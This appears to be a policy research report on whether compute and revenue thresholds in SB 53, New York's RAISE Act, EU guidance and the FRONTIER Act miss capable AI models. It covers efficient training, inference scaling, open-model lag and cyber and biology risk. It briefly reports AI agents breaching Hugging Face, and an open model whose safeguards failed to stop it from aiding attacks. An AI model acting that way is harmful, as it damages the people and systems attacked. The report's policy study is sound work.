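The derivation assumes that all of a model's loss can be removed, but in Hoffmann and colleagues' full formula a loss of 1.69 remains however long the model trains. For a model with 70 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens, cutting the total loss by 2 per cent would take about five times the compute, rather than the 15 per cent increase the derivation gives.

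The calculation also assumes that fine-tuning is just more ordinary training. Well-chosen fine-tuning can achieve much more, and Pistillo and Villalobos themselves cite a method that drastically improved performance on practical tasks with 0.1 to 1 per cent of the pre-training compute. The 15 per cent figure is a reasonable way to ignore trivial changes, but it does not mark where new abilities appear.

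The table applies each rule to a company that fine-tunes another company's model.

| Rule | What it decides | Adds 2 × 10^25 to a model of 9 × 10^25 | Adds 4 × 10^25 to a model of 2 × 10^26 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, narrow reading | Whether the second company is a frontier developer | No | No |
| SB 53, broad reading | The same | Yes | Yes |
| SB 1047 (vetoed) | Whether the result is a new covered model | No, because the original was not covered | Yes |
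| European Commission, one third | Whether the second company normally becomes the provider | No (22 per cent) | No (20 per cent) |
| Pistillo and Villalobos, 15 per cent | Whether the fine-tuning counts towards the total | Yes, which takes the total above 10^26 | Yes, but the model was already above 10^26 |

### Short training runs with large effects

All these rules measure how much computation a developer adds. They do little about a small model that improves greatly with a little extra training, because the total computation may still be far below the threshold.

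The clearest example is R1-Zero, an experimental model that DeepSeek made from the base version of V3 just before R1. DeepSeek trained it with reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, without first showing it any worked solutions. Epoch AI reports that its score on the 2024 AIME mathematics competition rose from 10 to 71 per cent after 8,000 training steps, and estimates that those steps used about a fifth as much compute as V3's pre-training. DeepSeek's own cost figures suggest an even smaller share, since the $294,000 it reported for R1's extra training is less than 6 per cent of the pre-training cost.

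With Epoch AI's higher figure, the total for R1-Zero is about 4 × 10^24 operations. Pistillo and Villalobos's rule would count the reinforcement learning, since a fifth is more than 15 per cent, but the total would still be only 4 per cent of the American threshold. If another company had done the extra training, the Commission's one-third rule would not normally have made that company a provider.

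OpenAI's o1 seems to show the same effect in a larger model. Epoch AI compares GPT-4o with o1-high, the setting in which o1 reasons longest. Scores rose from 48 to 77 per cent on the science questions of GPQA Diamond, and from 50 to 95 per cent on the hardest level of MATH, a mathematics test. Epoch AI thinks o1's additional training probably took less than a tenth of GPT-4o's pre-training compute, and that using the same amount for more pre-training would have changed little. But o1's base model and compute are both Epoch AI's guesses, and part of the gain comes from o1's longer answers.

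These results are mostly for mathematics and science questions with definite answers, which suit reinforcement learning because a program can check them. The results also depend on a strong base model. Some researchers think fine-tuning mainly brings out abilities that pre-training has already created. Even if they are right, this should not reassure a regulator, because someone who wants to misuse a model cares about what it can do after fine-tuning.

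Reasoning training may not stay small. In 2025 Epoch AI estimated that the compute used for it was growing about tenfold every three to five months, compared with four- or fivefold a year for pre-training. That pace can't last, because once reasoning training uses most of a developer's compute, it can grow only as fast as the developer's total compute. SB 53 counts reinforcement learning, so heavy use of it would push some models over the threshold. But total compute would be a poorer guide to a model's ability if each operation of reasoning training kept adding more ability than an operation of pre-training. A legislature could in principle weight the two differently, but Epoch AI says researchers don't yet understand how much each contributes or how they interact.

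Some of the compute behind recent results may not count toward the thresholds. In 2025, AI systems from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the start-up Harmonic reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI's researchers gave much of the credit to their reward models, separate models that score another model's attempts during reinforcement learning. The Commission's guidelines let providers leave out the compute used to train reward models, and SB 53 does not mention reward models.

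A developer can also save compute by enlarging a model it has already trained. It adds untrained parameters to a small model and continues training, so the larger model doesn't learn everything from the beginning. Pistillo and Villalobos find savings of 20 to 76 per cent in published experiments. In one experiment, the enlarged models matched models trained from scratch with about half the compute, and training the small starting model took only 1 per cent of the total. SB 53 would probably count the small model's training too, but this would hardly reduce the saving. Pistillo and Villalobos suggest lowering the American threshold to 5 × 10^25 operations for enlarged models, or 2 × 10^25 to be cautious.

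California's legislators accepted part of this risk for political reasons. A second Assembly committee analysis lists the exclusion of foundation models below the compute threshold among the changes that narrowed SB 53 to address opponents' concerns.

### More computation for each answer

Inference scaling improves a model's answers without further training. The model can write a long chain of reasoning before it answers, or make many attempts from which a program picks the best. At two operations per active parameter for each token, a model with 37 billion active parameters uses about 4 × 10^13 operations to write 500 tokens. Making 100 attempts of 50,000 tokens each takes about 4 × 10^17 operations, 10,000 times as many, but doesn't change the model's training compute.

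Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, argues that this threatens the whole approach of regulating models by training compute. Earlier research suggests that ten times as much computation at use often helps as much as 3 to 10 times as much pre-training. Ord uses a rule of thumb from within this range:

effective orders of magnitude = orders of magnitude of pre-training + 0.7 × orders of magnitude of extra inference

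An order of magnitude is a factor of ten, so 10,000 times the usual computation is four orders of magnitude more. A model trained with 10^24 operations and given that much extra computation for each answer would score 24 + 0.7 × 4 = 26.8. It would perform roughly like a model trained with 10^27 operations, although its training compute is only a hundredth of SB 53's threshold. A model trained with 4 × 10^24 operations, about the same as R1, would need about 100 times the usual computation to match one trained at that threshold. If the true multiplier were 0.5 instead of 0.7, it would need about 600 times.

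Pistillo and Villalobos similarly estimate that, for most tasks, 100 to 1,000 times the normal computation at use can replace about a hundredfold increase in training compute, and that further increases bring little benefit. For mathematics and programming, they estimate that 100,000 to a million times the normal computation at use can replace a 1,000- to 10,000-fold increase in training compute. In one mathematics test, making ten times as many attempts helped as much as using five times the training compute, which almost exactly matches Ord's factor of 0.7.

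The benefit varies so much because extra attempts help only if someone can tell which one is right. A hacker can run attack code and see whether it works, so inference scaling could add a lot to a small model's cyber capabilities. Someone seeking help with a biological weapon can't quickly check a thousand answers. Long reasoning might still help with planning, but the evidence from mathematics and programming gives little indication of how much.

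Ord also says many techniques reach a plateau beyond which more computation doesn't help. A model of GPT-4's level might make little use of 100,000 times the usual amount. But developers have been raising these limits quickly. OpenAI showed that its o3 model was still improving on a reasoning test when it used about 10,000 times as much computation as o1-mini, its smallest reasoning model, used. Ord thinks OpenAI's deep research tool, which is based on o3, may well perform better than a system pre-trained with 10^26 operations, even if its own training used fewer.

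Cost is a stronger limit for a company with many customers. Suppose one developer trains a model with 10^26 operations, and another uses 4 × 10^24 and makes up the difference with 100 times as many tokens per answer. If both use about 20 training tokens per parameter, as Hoffmann and colleagues recommend, the second model has a fifth as many parameters as the first, and each answer takes about 20 times as much computation. If the first model's answers are 500 tokens long, the second developer's extra computation on answers cancels out its savings on training after about 5.5 billion answers, a number a popular chatbot could reach quickly.

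An attacker who needs 10,000 good answers would use only about 2 × 10^20 operations, a tiny fraction of any large training run. So although heavy computation per answer discourages companies from avoiding the threshold this way, it doesn't protect the public from somebody who wants a few very good answers. It does limit attacks that need many copies of a model at once. As Ord notes, using 100 times as much computation per task lets the same chips handle only a hundredth as many tasks.

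Tools also make a model more capable. A model that can search the web, run programs and correct its own mistakes can do much more than the same model in a plain chat window. Epoch AI cites o3, which scored much higher with tools than without them, and Claude Code, which gives Anthropic's models access to a programmer's files and software.

SB 53's definition refers only to computation for training and later modification. The near-identical definitions in New York's amended RAISE Act and the FRONTIER Act bill probably leave out computation at use too. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) finds that the EU AI Act's threshold, Executive Order 14110 and Britain's emerging code of practice for frontier AI do not address it either. The Commission's guidelines count the computation a model uses to write private training data, but not what it uses to answer customers. If a provider argues that its model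 is less capable than its training compute suggests, the guidelines advise it to describe the tools it expects the model to use, so the Commission can take them into account.

Pistillo and Villalobos recommend converting extra computation at use into an equivalent amount of training. A model trained with 10^24 operations that routinely used 1,000 times the usual computation would count as if its training had taken 10^26. But this total would depend on how people used the model as well as how the developer trained it. A developer that publishes its weights can't know how long other people will let the model run, and the same file could exceed the threshold on some computers but not others.

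Ord suggests keeping the test on the model itself but setting a lower threshold, such as 10^24 operations, for models whose post-training lets them benefit from large amounts of computation at use. This would have covered R1. Regulators would have to decide which kinds of post-training qualify, and Ord concedes that the rule would be more complex and its boundaries less clear.

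## Which capable models do the laws miss today, and how dangerous are they?

Most leading developers keep their training compute secret, so nobody outside the companies can compile a complete list of the capable models that the thresholds miss. Existing estimates put several strong models, including some from American companies, far below 10^26 operations. Open-weight models, whose developers publish the parameters for anyone to run, have recently trailed the best closed models by about four to seven months. How dangerous the missed models are depends on whether governments and defenders can use those months to prepare, and on whether every new threat appears first in a model the laws cover.

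### Where current models fall

Epoch AI publishes the fullest set of training-compute estimates. Where it can, it calculates compute from a model's size and the amount of training text, or from the number of chips and the length of the run. Where developers reveal neither, it sometimes estimates compute from test scores. On models whose compute Epoch already knew, this method was off by a factor of 2.2 on average. For example, it put Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B at 1.5 × 10^25 operations, above the European threshold, when the true figure was 7.9 × 10^24. The method also assumes that all developers get roughly the same ability from each operation, so it cannot be used to identify an unusually efficient model.

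The table uses estimates from Epoch AI and, for two Chinese models, calculations from the standard formula. "Confident", "likely" and "speculative" are Epoch's own labels. The last column gives each model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests. The original GPT-4 scores 126. The scores come from several editions of the index, which can differ by a point or two.

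| Position | Model | Released | Estimated training compute (FLOP) | Basis | Index score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above 10^26 | Grok 4 (xAI) | July 2025 | 5 × 10^26 | Speculative | 147 |
| | Grok 3 (xAI) | February 2025 | 3.5 × 10^26 | Likely | 139 |
| | Claude Opus 4 (Anthropic) | May 2025 | 1.5 × 10^26 | Speculative; could be as low as 5 × 10^25 | 143 |
| Between 10^25 and 10^26 | GPT-5 (OpenAI) | August 2025 | 6.6 × 10^25 | Speculative | 150 |
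| | GPT-4.5 (OpenAI) | February 2025 | 6.4 × 10^25 | Test scores | – |
| | Claude 3.7 Sonnet (Anthropic) | February 2025 | 3.3 × 10^25 | Likely | 142 |
| | Qwen3-Max (Alibaba) | September 2025 | 1.5 × 10^25 | Speculative | 145 |
| Close to 10^25 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | 2026 | 9.4 to 9.7 × 10^24, before post-training | Formula | – |
| Below 10^25 | GLM-5 (Z.ai) | February 2026 | 6.8 × 10^24, before post-training | Formula | 147 |
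| | Kimi K2.5 (Moonshot) | January 2026 | 5.8 × 10^24 | Likely | 148 |
| | gpt-oss-120b (OpenAI) | August 2025 | 4.9 × 10^24 | Confident | 141 |
| | DeepSeek-V3.2 | December 2025 | 4.2 × 10^24 | Likely | 146 |
| | o4-mini (OpenAI) | April 2025 | No figure, but probably below 10^25 | Small size | 147 |
| Unknown | Kimi K3 (Moonshot) | July 2026 | None found | – | – |
| | GLM-5.3 (Z.ai) | 2026 | None found | – | – |
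| | MiMo-V2.6-Pro (Xiaomi) | 2026 | None found | – | – |
| | GPT-5.4 mini (OpenAI) | March 2026 | None found | – | 149 |
| | Gemini 3.5 Flash (Google) | May 2026 | None found | – | 156 |
| | Claude Opus 4.7 (Anthropic) | April 2026 | None found | – | 156 |
| | GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) | April 2026 | None found | – | 158 |
| | GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | September 2026 | None found | – | 166 |

DeepSeek V4 Pro is almost exactly at the European threshold. It has 49 billion active parameters, according to NVIDIA's *DeepSeek-V4-Pro*, and SemiAnalysis' *Inference Dashboard* gives its training text as more than 32 trillion tokens. Its pre-training therefore took about

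6 × (4.9 × 10^10) × (3.2 × 10^13) ≈ 9.4 × 10^24 FLOP

An independent guide to the model's technical report, *DeepSeek V4*, gives the amount of training text as 33 trillion tokens, which raises the compute total to 9.7 × 10^24 operations. DeepSeek did not specify the compute for post-training. Post-training for the earlier V3.2 used more than a tenth as much compute as pre-training, and a similar share for V4 Pro would bring its total just past 10^25. The American threshold would still be nearly ten times higher.

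Kimi K3 is harder to place because the amount of text it was trained on does not seem to be public. GenAI Assembling's *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report* gives it 104.2 billion active parameters, more than twice as many as V4 Pro. A model of that size would need to train on about 16 trillion tokens to reach the European threshold and 160 trillion to reach the American one. If Moonshot used anything close to the 32 trillion tokens that DeepSeek used, K3 falls between the two thresholds.

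Recode China AI's *DeepSeek Didn't Show Up* reports that GLM-5 has 40 billion active parameters and was trained on 28.5 trillion tokens. No comparable figures have turned up for its successor, GLM-5.3. But GLM-5.3 is very probably below the American threshold of 10^26 operations, because Z.ai would have needed about 15 times the compute it used to pre-train GLM-5 to reach it.

Some models below 10^25 score as well as Grok 4, which had the biggest training run in the table. Kimi K2.5 scored slightly higher than Grok 4 about six months later, with roughly 1/86 of the estimated compute, but the margins of error overlap almost completely, so this is best treated as a tie. OpenAI's o4-mini, released three months before Grok 4, scored within a point of it. These comparisons probably favor the smaller models, because xAI, which made Grok 4, seems to have got unusually little performance from its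 compute. Andrew Lohn of Georgetown University, quoted in Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, thinks the company "kind of tried to brute force their way to a result".

GPT-5 is a more awkward case for the American laws because it had the highest index score of any model when it came out, yet Epoch's estimate puts it below their threshold. Transformer reports Epoch's finding that GPT-5 used less pre-training compute than GPT-4.5, although earlier versions of GPT had each used roughly 100 times as much as the one before. The figures in the table seem to contradict this finding, but Epoch inferred the one for GPT-4.5 from test scores, which underestimates the compute of a model that performs poorly for its size. The figure for GPT-5 is also speculative, and if the true figure is about 50% higher, GPT-5 did reach 10^26.

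The dip in training compute may have been temporary. OpenAI had about 500,000 chips at the start of 2025, and a run of 10^27 operations would have used around half of them for three months. In the meantime, reinforcement learning could improve models with less compute. Epoch's researchers expected GPT-6 to use more pre-training compute than GPT-4.5, but there seems to be no public estimate to confirm this.

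Reinforcement learning may also have taken other recent American models over the threshold, because SB 53 counts the compute it uses. Zilan Qian of the Centre for the Governance of AI cites a SemiAnalysis estimate that post-training's share of OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined compute would rise from about 5 per cent in early 2024 to 55 per cent by late 2026. These are shares of all the companies' compute, so they only roughly indicate how much post-training went into any one model.

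SB 53 does little to show which models are above its training-compute threshold. The list of contents for a transparency report, in AGORA's *California Senate Bill 53* (2025), does not include training compute. A developer may also put the required information in the longer document it would publish with a model anyway, so the existence of a report doesn't show whether the model is above the threshold. The public therefore cannot tell whether any duties apply to GPT-5.4 mini, which scores about as well as GPT-5 did.

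### More covered models every year

Efficient models stay below the thresholds, but more models are crossing them as budgets grow. By mid-2025, Epoch AI had identified 33 models trained with at least 10^25 operations, and another 22 that it thought were below that level but might have reached it. Only Grok 3 and Claude Opus 4 had estimates above 10^26.

In *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, Kumar and Manning forecast that between 103 and 306 models will exceed 10^25 FLOP of training compute by the end of 2028, and that between 45 and 148 will exceed 10^26 (90 per cent intervals). They expect the total compute that the industry devotes to AI to grow about fourfold a year. They assume that 30 to 40 per cent of it goes to training models for release, and that developers will divide this share among large and small models in the same proportions as they did between 2017 and 2023.

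Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) uses a different method and reaches similar numbers. Its central forecast is about 30 models above 10^26 by the start of 2027 and 235 by 2030. A smooth curve between those points gives a little over 100 at the end of 2028, which is within Kumar and Manning's range. The 2030 forecast ranges from 61 if investment stalls to 528 if it booms.

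Nobody can check these forecasts while the leading companies keep their figures secret. The number of models that legally count could also be higher than forecast, because Epoch counts a base model and all its post-trained versions as one model, whereas SB 53 seems to treat each version separately. But it could be lower because, as Kumar and Manning point out, American and European rules don't apply to models that companies offer only in other countries, such as China.

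Kumar and Manning also forecast how many new models each year will be within a factor of ten of the largest training run at the time. Their median forecast stays between 14 and 16 a year through 2028, so most of the growth in the number of models above 10^26 will come from models further below the largest run.

### How far behind are the missed models?

Nobody directly measures how far uncovered models lag behind covered ones, but researchers do measure how far open-weight models trail closed ones. That gap is a reasonable substitute when considering the American threshold, because Epoch's estimates include no open-weight model above 10^26 operations. It is imperfect because a small closed model from an American company could match the leading models sooner than open-weight models do.

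In May 2026 Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. Epoch AI's *Open models lag closed models by 4 months* uses a lenient test, in which an open model has caught up if it beats the older closed model in at least 5 per cent of simulations that allow for error in the scores. A stricter test, which uses the best estimate of the open model's score, gives a gap of six months. *How far behind is open-source AI?*, which uses a different index, puts the gap at about two to three and a half months.

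For hacking skills the lag is a little longer. In July 2026, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) published its first analysis of the lag, which found that open-weight models were four to seven months behind the frontier, down from a previous six to ten, according to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*. Lyptus Research found a lag of 5.7 months on a separate set of 291 tasks, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. In October, Epoch AI's *Data Insights* placed GLM-5.3, the best open model on its cyber index, six to seven months behind.

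The gap between Chinese and American models may now be growing. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* suggested in late November that Chinese models could fall as much as nine months behind, because the United States has tightened its export rules and American companies have made their models harder to distil. It does not explain the nine-month estimate. On the Artificial Analysis index, the leading Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 47, compared with 65 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. A few months earlier, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, the best Chinese models were three points behind Claude Opus 5. Artificial Analysis changed its tests in between, which may explain some of the apparent widening.

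Public tests may make the missed models look more capable than they are. The blog post *GLM-5.2 is the new best open model* argues that distilled models do well on benchmarks and common tasks but worse on unusual ones. Kimi K3's results in one government test offer some support for this. British and American testers gave it 41 real flaws in the engine that runs programs inside Google's Chrome browser and measured how far it got towards a working attack on each. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that K3 beat every other open model but could not manage the hardest levels.

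An attacker, however, can make up for a weaker model by letting it run for longer. Lyptus measured the length of hacking task that a model could handle, in terms of the time a human would need. When the researchers raised the limit for OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex from two million tokens to ten million, that length rose from 3.1 hours to 10.5. Lyptus found that the best models' figure doubles every 5.7 months, so the extra tokens were worth about ten months of progress:

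5.7 × log₂(10.5 / 3.1) ≈ 10 months

GPT-5.3 Codex is a closed model, and open models may gain less. But if they gain even half as much, a patient attacker could make up most of the lag on this kind of task.

In April 2026, AISI recorded some of its largest jumps ever in hacking ability with two closed models, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Both were probably trained with more than 10^26 operations, though no public estimate confirms this. If so, an uncovered model would reach similar skills between August and November 2026 with a lag of four to seven months, or in January 2027 with a lag of nine months. These lags are close to the two to eight months that the efficiency trends predict for an ability first seen at twice the threshold.

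Epoch AI reports that Chinese models lag by seven months on average, with gaps ranging from four to 14 months. A government planning for the worst would assume a four-month lag rather than rely on the average.

### Are the missed models dangerous yet?

The best evidence that these models are dangerous concerns hacking. When a company repairs a flaw in open-source software, the repair often becomes public before users receive the update, and an attacker who reads it can work out what the flaw was. In an October 2026 test described in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, GLM-5.3 turned published Firefox repairs into working attacks for six releases before the updates had shipped. Each attack cost roughly $1,000 to develop and would have required only one click from the victim.

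Safeguards provide less protection on these models than on closed ones. A company that runs its own model can watch for misuse and close accounts, but it can't recall weights that people have already downloaded. The government testers found that Kimi K3's safeguards did nothing to stop it from helping with attacks. Some developers take precautions that the law doesn't require. Z.ai, for instance, delayed releasing GLM-5.3's weights because of the cybersecurity risk.

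None of this is a catastrophe as SB 53 defines it, since a browser attack is only one step towards harm on that scale. There is also no sign so far of a large increase in smaller crimes. Polls by Epoch AI and Ipsos in June and September 2026 found no detectable increase in the share of American adults who had experienced a cyber incident. But the polls surveyed individuals, so they provide little evidence about attacks on companies or power grids, and no poll can measure the chance of a rare disaster.

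Intelligence agencies are more worried. Axios' *Kimi K3 shocked the world. These other AI models could be next* (2026) quotes an April report from the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. In it, the agencies warned that AI able to cripple governments and businesses was close: "The timeline is not years, it is months." They were writing about frontier AI in general, but if uncovered models lag the frontier by four to nine months, the warning would apply to them within about a year.

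The evidence is thinner for biological and chemical weapons. In December 2025, AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* found that the best models outperformed experts with doctorates at answering open-ended questions, writing laboratory protocols and working out why an experiment had failed. It estimated that open models lag four to eight months behind overall. No public study seems to have measured the lag in biology, but if it is the same, open models reached this level between about April and August 2026. Enabling an amateur to produce a weapon would still take more than doing well on such tests.

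### What is the warning time worth?

Supporters of the threshold can reasonably reply that a new danger will usually appear first in one of the most expensive models, whose developer has to look for it and publish what it finds. Everyone else would then have several months to prepare before a cheaper model can do the same. AISI similarly describes the gap as preparation time, in which defenders can use the best closed models before attackers get comparable ones without the safeguards.

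The reply assumes that the laws will cover the first dangerous model, but the most capable model may not be above the threshold. GPT-5, the most capable model in the world in August 2025, was below the American threshold if the estimate of its training compute is right. SB 53 was not yet in force, and OpenAI published its own tests anyway, so the gap did little harm.

The warning also has to reach people who can use it. SB 53 does this well for released models, because a large developer must publish its summary of catastrophic risks by release day. It does less for models that a company uses only internally, since only state officials with a specific need to know may see the regular summaries of the catastrophic risks from those models. Reports of serious incidents can go to the federal government, but the public gets only an anonymised summary once a year, starting in 2027. If an incident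 happens in February 2027, the public might first read about it in January 2028, and by then an open-weight model would probably have the same ability.

Whether a few months are enough depends on the threat. In cybersecurity, they can help a lot. A software company with early access to a model like Mythos Preview can find and repair flaws in its own products before an open model can find them. But the Firefox test shows that each repair gives attackers a new opening if it becomes public before the update ships. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, could close that opening by changing how it releases updates, and a few months is enough time to do so. Hospitals and small businesses that take a year to install updates would gain much less.

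Defenders can use the uncovered models too. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during a breach by OpenAI's agents. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that systems that stop one attack can stop millions more. A critic quoted in the article calls this overstated, arguing that a criminal gang can change its tactics in a week, faster than a hospital can.

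A few months help much less in biology. Governments can ask companies that sell synthetic DNA to screen their orders more carefully, but developing and stockpiling a vaccine normally takes years. A covered model's risk report would still be useful as a warning, but it would not give a government enough time to solve the problem.

### Biology models that give no warning

Some models, such as specialised biology models, could be dangerous even if no covered model came first. Developers train these on DNA or protein sequences instead of ordinary text, and scientists use them to predict how a protein folds or to design a new one. The worry is that someone could use one to make a virus more harmful. Epoch AI searched for biology models trained with at least 10^25 operations and found none, so every publicly known one appears to have used less than a tenth of the American threshold.

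SB 53 covers only general-purpose foundation models, so a model trained only on protein sequences would probably not qualify, however much compute was used to train it. None of the American state laws includes the separate, lower compute threshold that Executive Order 14110 set for biological models.

It is hard to say how much this gap matters. A specialised model produces sequences or structures, not instructions, so its user still needs the skill to make something from its output. A general model could supply some of that skill, and might operate the specialised model on the user's behalf. SB 53 would then apply to the general model if it was above the threshold and contributed materially to the harm. If the general model was an open-weight model like Kimi K2.5, the act would apply to neither model.

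California's legislators wrote in the act's findings that if models from smaller companies or behind the frontier came to pose a catastrophic risk, "additional legislation may be needed at that time". Such models seem close to posing that risk through hacking, and may already do so. But the finding refers only to foundation models, so any resulting legislation could still leave out the specialised biology models.

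## Would a revenue threshold catch the missed models?

The $500 million revenue test in SB 53 and New York's amended RAISE Act does not catch the missed models, because a company owes the full duties only if it also meets the compute test. The revenue test can therefore only reduce the number of companies that owe those duties. To cover more models, a legislature would have to make revenue an alternative to compute, or use it alone.

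### Four kinds of model

The table shows how SB 53 would treat new models like these. It relies on the compute estimates given earlier, some of which are rough.

| | Developer's revenue above $500 million | Developer's revenue $500 million or less |
|---|---|---|
| Model above 10^26 | Grok 4 (xAI): full duties | No confirmed example: basic duties, no fines |
| Model below 10^26 | gpt-oss-120b (OpenAI) and Qwen3-Max (Alibaba): no transparency report or risk assessment | GLM-5 (Z.ai): no duties |

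Alibaba's revenue is well over $100 billion a year, mostly from online shopping. Z.ai reported 2024 revenue of about 312 million yuan, or $43 million, in the prospectus for its Hong Kong share listing. Its revenue would have had to grow more than elevenfold in 2025 to pass $500 million before it released GLM-5.

xAI almost provides an example for the empty cell. When it released Grok 3 in February 2025, the company was less than two years old and earned little. But SB 53 adds the revenue of affiliates, including companies under common control, and Elon Musk also controlled the social network X, which earned billions. If the act had been in force, xAI would probably have counted as large.

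A law that covered every foundation model meeting either the compute threshold or the revenue threshold would include gpt-oss-120b and Qwen3-Max. A revenue threshold alone would also cover both, but it would exclude a frontier model from a company with little revenue. Neither version would cover GLM-5.

A revenue test alone would also cover models that few people worry about. In 2023 Bloomberg, the financial data company, trained a language model for financial text with about 2 × 10^23 operations, a five-hundredth of the American threshold. Bloomberg's revenue is more than $10 billion a year, so under such a test it could have to assess a similar model for catastrophic risk today.

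### How the figure reached $500 million

California's first financial test was based on a model's training cost rather than its developer's revenue. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, a paper for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) recall that critics of SB 1047 expected falling prices to push ordinary models above the bill's 10^26 compute threshold. An amendment therefore added a minimum training cost of $100 million.

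In early July 2025, SB 53 defined a large developer as anyone who had trained at least one foundation model with more than 10^26 operations, and it had no financial test. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for a hearing on 16 July, describes an agreed amendment that also required annual revenue above $100 million. The committee wanted to spare smaller startups, and it took the figure from a transparency proposal that Anthropic had published nine days before the hearing.

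The committee also presented the amendment as a response to the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models, the expert group that Governor Newsom convened after vetoing SB 1047. The group had concluded that compute was an imperfect measure, best used as an easy first filter. A second condition can exempt companies that the compute test covers unnecessarily, but it can't catch dangerous models that the test misses.

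Amendments on 5 September raised the revenue threshold to $500 million but restored some duties for companies with less revenue, which the July amendment would have exempted completely. In an analysis for a hearing six days later, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection lists the increase among the changes that narrowed the bill to answer opponents' concerns, but gives no calculation linking either figure to risk.

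Another September change mattered more for small models. Under the July bill, once a company had trained one model above 10^26, its duties covered all of its foundation models. The company had to publish a transparency report for each new one and explain in its safety protocol why it left any of them out. OpenAI has almost certainly trained a model above 10^26 by now, so it would have had to report on a new model like gpt-oss-120b. The final act requires reports only for models above the threshold.

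Three business groups, the California Chamber of Commerce, the Computer & Communications Industry Association and TechNet, objected that the bill should focus on "model risk, not developer size". They cited DeepSeek as proof that a small company could build a powerful model. They also quoted the Working Group, which called general thresholds based on company size "generally undesirable given the current AI landscape".

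DeepSeek is a poor example for their argument. Without the revenue test, startups with models trained on more than 10^26 operations would have to meet the full duties, but DeepSeek's V3 and R1 would still be exempt because they were trained with only about 4 per cent of that compute. The Working Group's objection is stronger against a law that uses revenue alone. The group warned that such a test could miss important small developers while covering huge companies in other industries that are only experimenting with AI.

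### Regulating the company instead of the model

Ball and Ramakrishnan want the law to apply to companies that do a lot of frontier AI research, regardless of the size of any particular model. Their sample wording defines a "covered frontier developer" as a company that spent more than $1 billion on such research in the previous calendar year or plans to spend that much in the current one. The figure is only illustrative. Because the test counts only spending on general-purpose AI, it largely avoids the Working Group's worry about companies in other industries. Bloomberg, for example, would be covered only if it made an enormous investment in AI.

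Their main argument is that many dangers come from how a company behaves, and a rule that assesses one model at a time can miss them. A company might guard a valuable algorithm so badly that a foreign government steals it, or fail to notice an employee sabotaging its safety systems. It might run hundreds of small models together as one powerful system. It might also own a capable model with no knowledge of dangerous biology and a weaker one with that knowledge, and the two could be riskier together than apart.

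Ball and Ramakrishnan compare AI companies with banks. A bank's products can become dangerous overnight if the bank's own controls fail, so many banking rules depend on the size of the institution. AI services also change after release, and their safety depends on continuous monitoring. Medicines, by contrast, change little after they leave the factory, so American regulators approve them one by one.

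Regulating the company also avoids arguments about what counts as a new model. SB 53 requires a report for each new or "substantially modified" frontier model, but developers constantly adjust and combine their models. Under company-based regulation, a company would report at regular intervals on any important new capabilities or dangerous tendencies it had found in its systems. It would also report major decisions between those dates, whether or not it called the result a new model.

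A revenue threshold would cover the biggest companies' small models, which are a real part of the gap. Ball and Ramakrishnan's examples are OpenAI's o1-mini and o3-mini, which were very probably trained with fewer than 10^26 operations. They wrote that o3-mini matched the full-size o1 in mathematics and coding only months after o1 appeared.

A legislature could get much of this benefit while keeping a compute threshold. Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest, as a possible intermediate step, applying rules about a company's conduct to any developer that has trained at least one model with more than 10^26 operations. The July version of SB 53 was close to this approach.

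The most obvious way to avoid a spending test is to split the research among several companies so that none exceeds the limit. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that courts and regulators already deal with this in banking and labour law by treating companies under common control as one. They also expect any such attempt to be easy to spot, because they count only five to ten American firms at the frontier.

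Much would still depend on how the law defines control and affiliates. Ball's own draft statute treats ownership of 25 per cent of a company's voting interests as control. The U.S. House of Representatives' text of the FRONTIER Act defines an affiliate as an entity that controls another, or is under its control, "through an intermediary". Read literally, that excludes a subsidiary that the parent company owns directly, though a court might well reject that reading.

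Accounting methods can also affect how much spending counts. A company that buys $1 billion of chips may spread the cost over five years in its accounts and show only $200 million a year. If the spending is for AI development, the FRONTIER Act counts the whole amount when the company pays or owes it, however the accounts treat it. Ball's draft counts expenditure recognised under standard American accounting rules, which might give a lower figure.

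### Who would still escape?

A laboratory can have billions of dollars to spend before it has a product to sell. Safe Superintelligence, which the former OpenAI chief scientist Ilya Sutskever co-founded in 2024, had raised about $3 billion by April 2025 without releasing a product. That would pay for about 20 training runs of 10^26 operations at $140 million each. If such a laboratory trained a frontier model, SB 53 would require only the basic report and incident reports, and the laboratory would not be fined for failing to provide them.

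New York's original law would have been better at catching the missed models, because its $100 million threshold was based on training spending, not revenue. Morrison Foerster notes that the switch to revenue in March 2026 narrowed the group of large developers.

The FRONTIER Act's test for a large developer requires both $50 million in revenue and $1 billion in AI spending over three years. The revenue requirement is low enough to include most companies that sell anything, but a laboratory with no sales would fall outside the large tier even if it spent $20 billion. There is no obvious safety reason for this exclusion. If the purpose is to protect companies that can't afford an audit, the spending test already does that.

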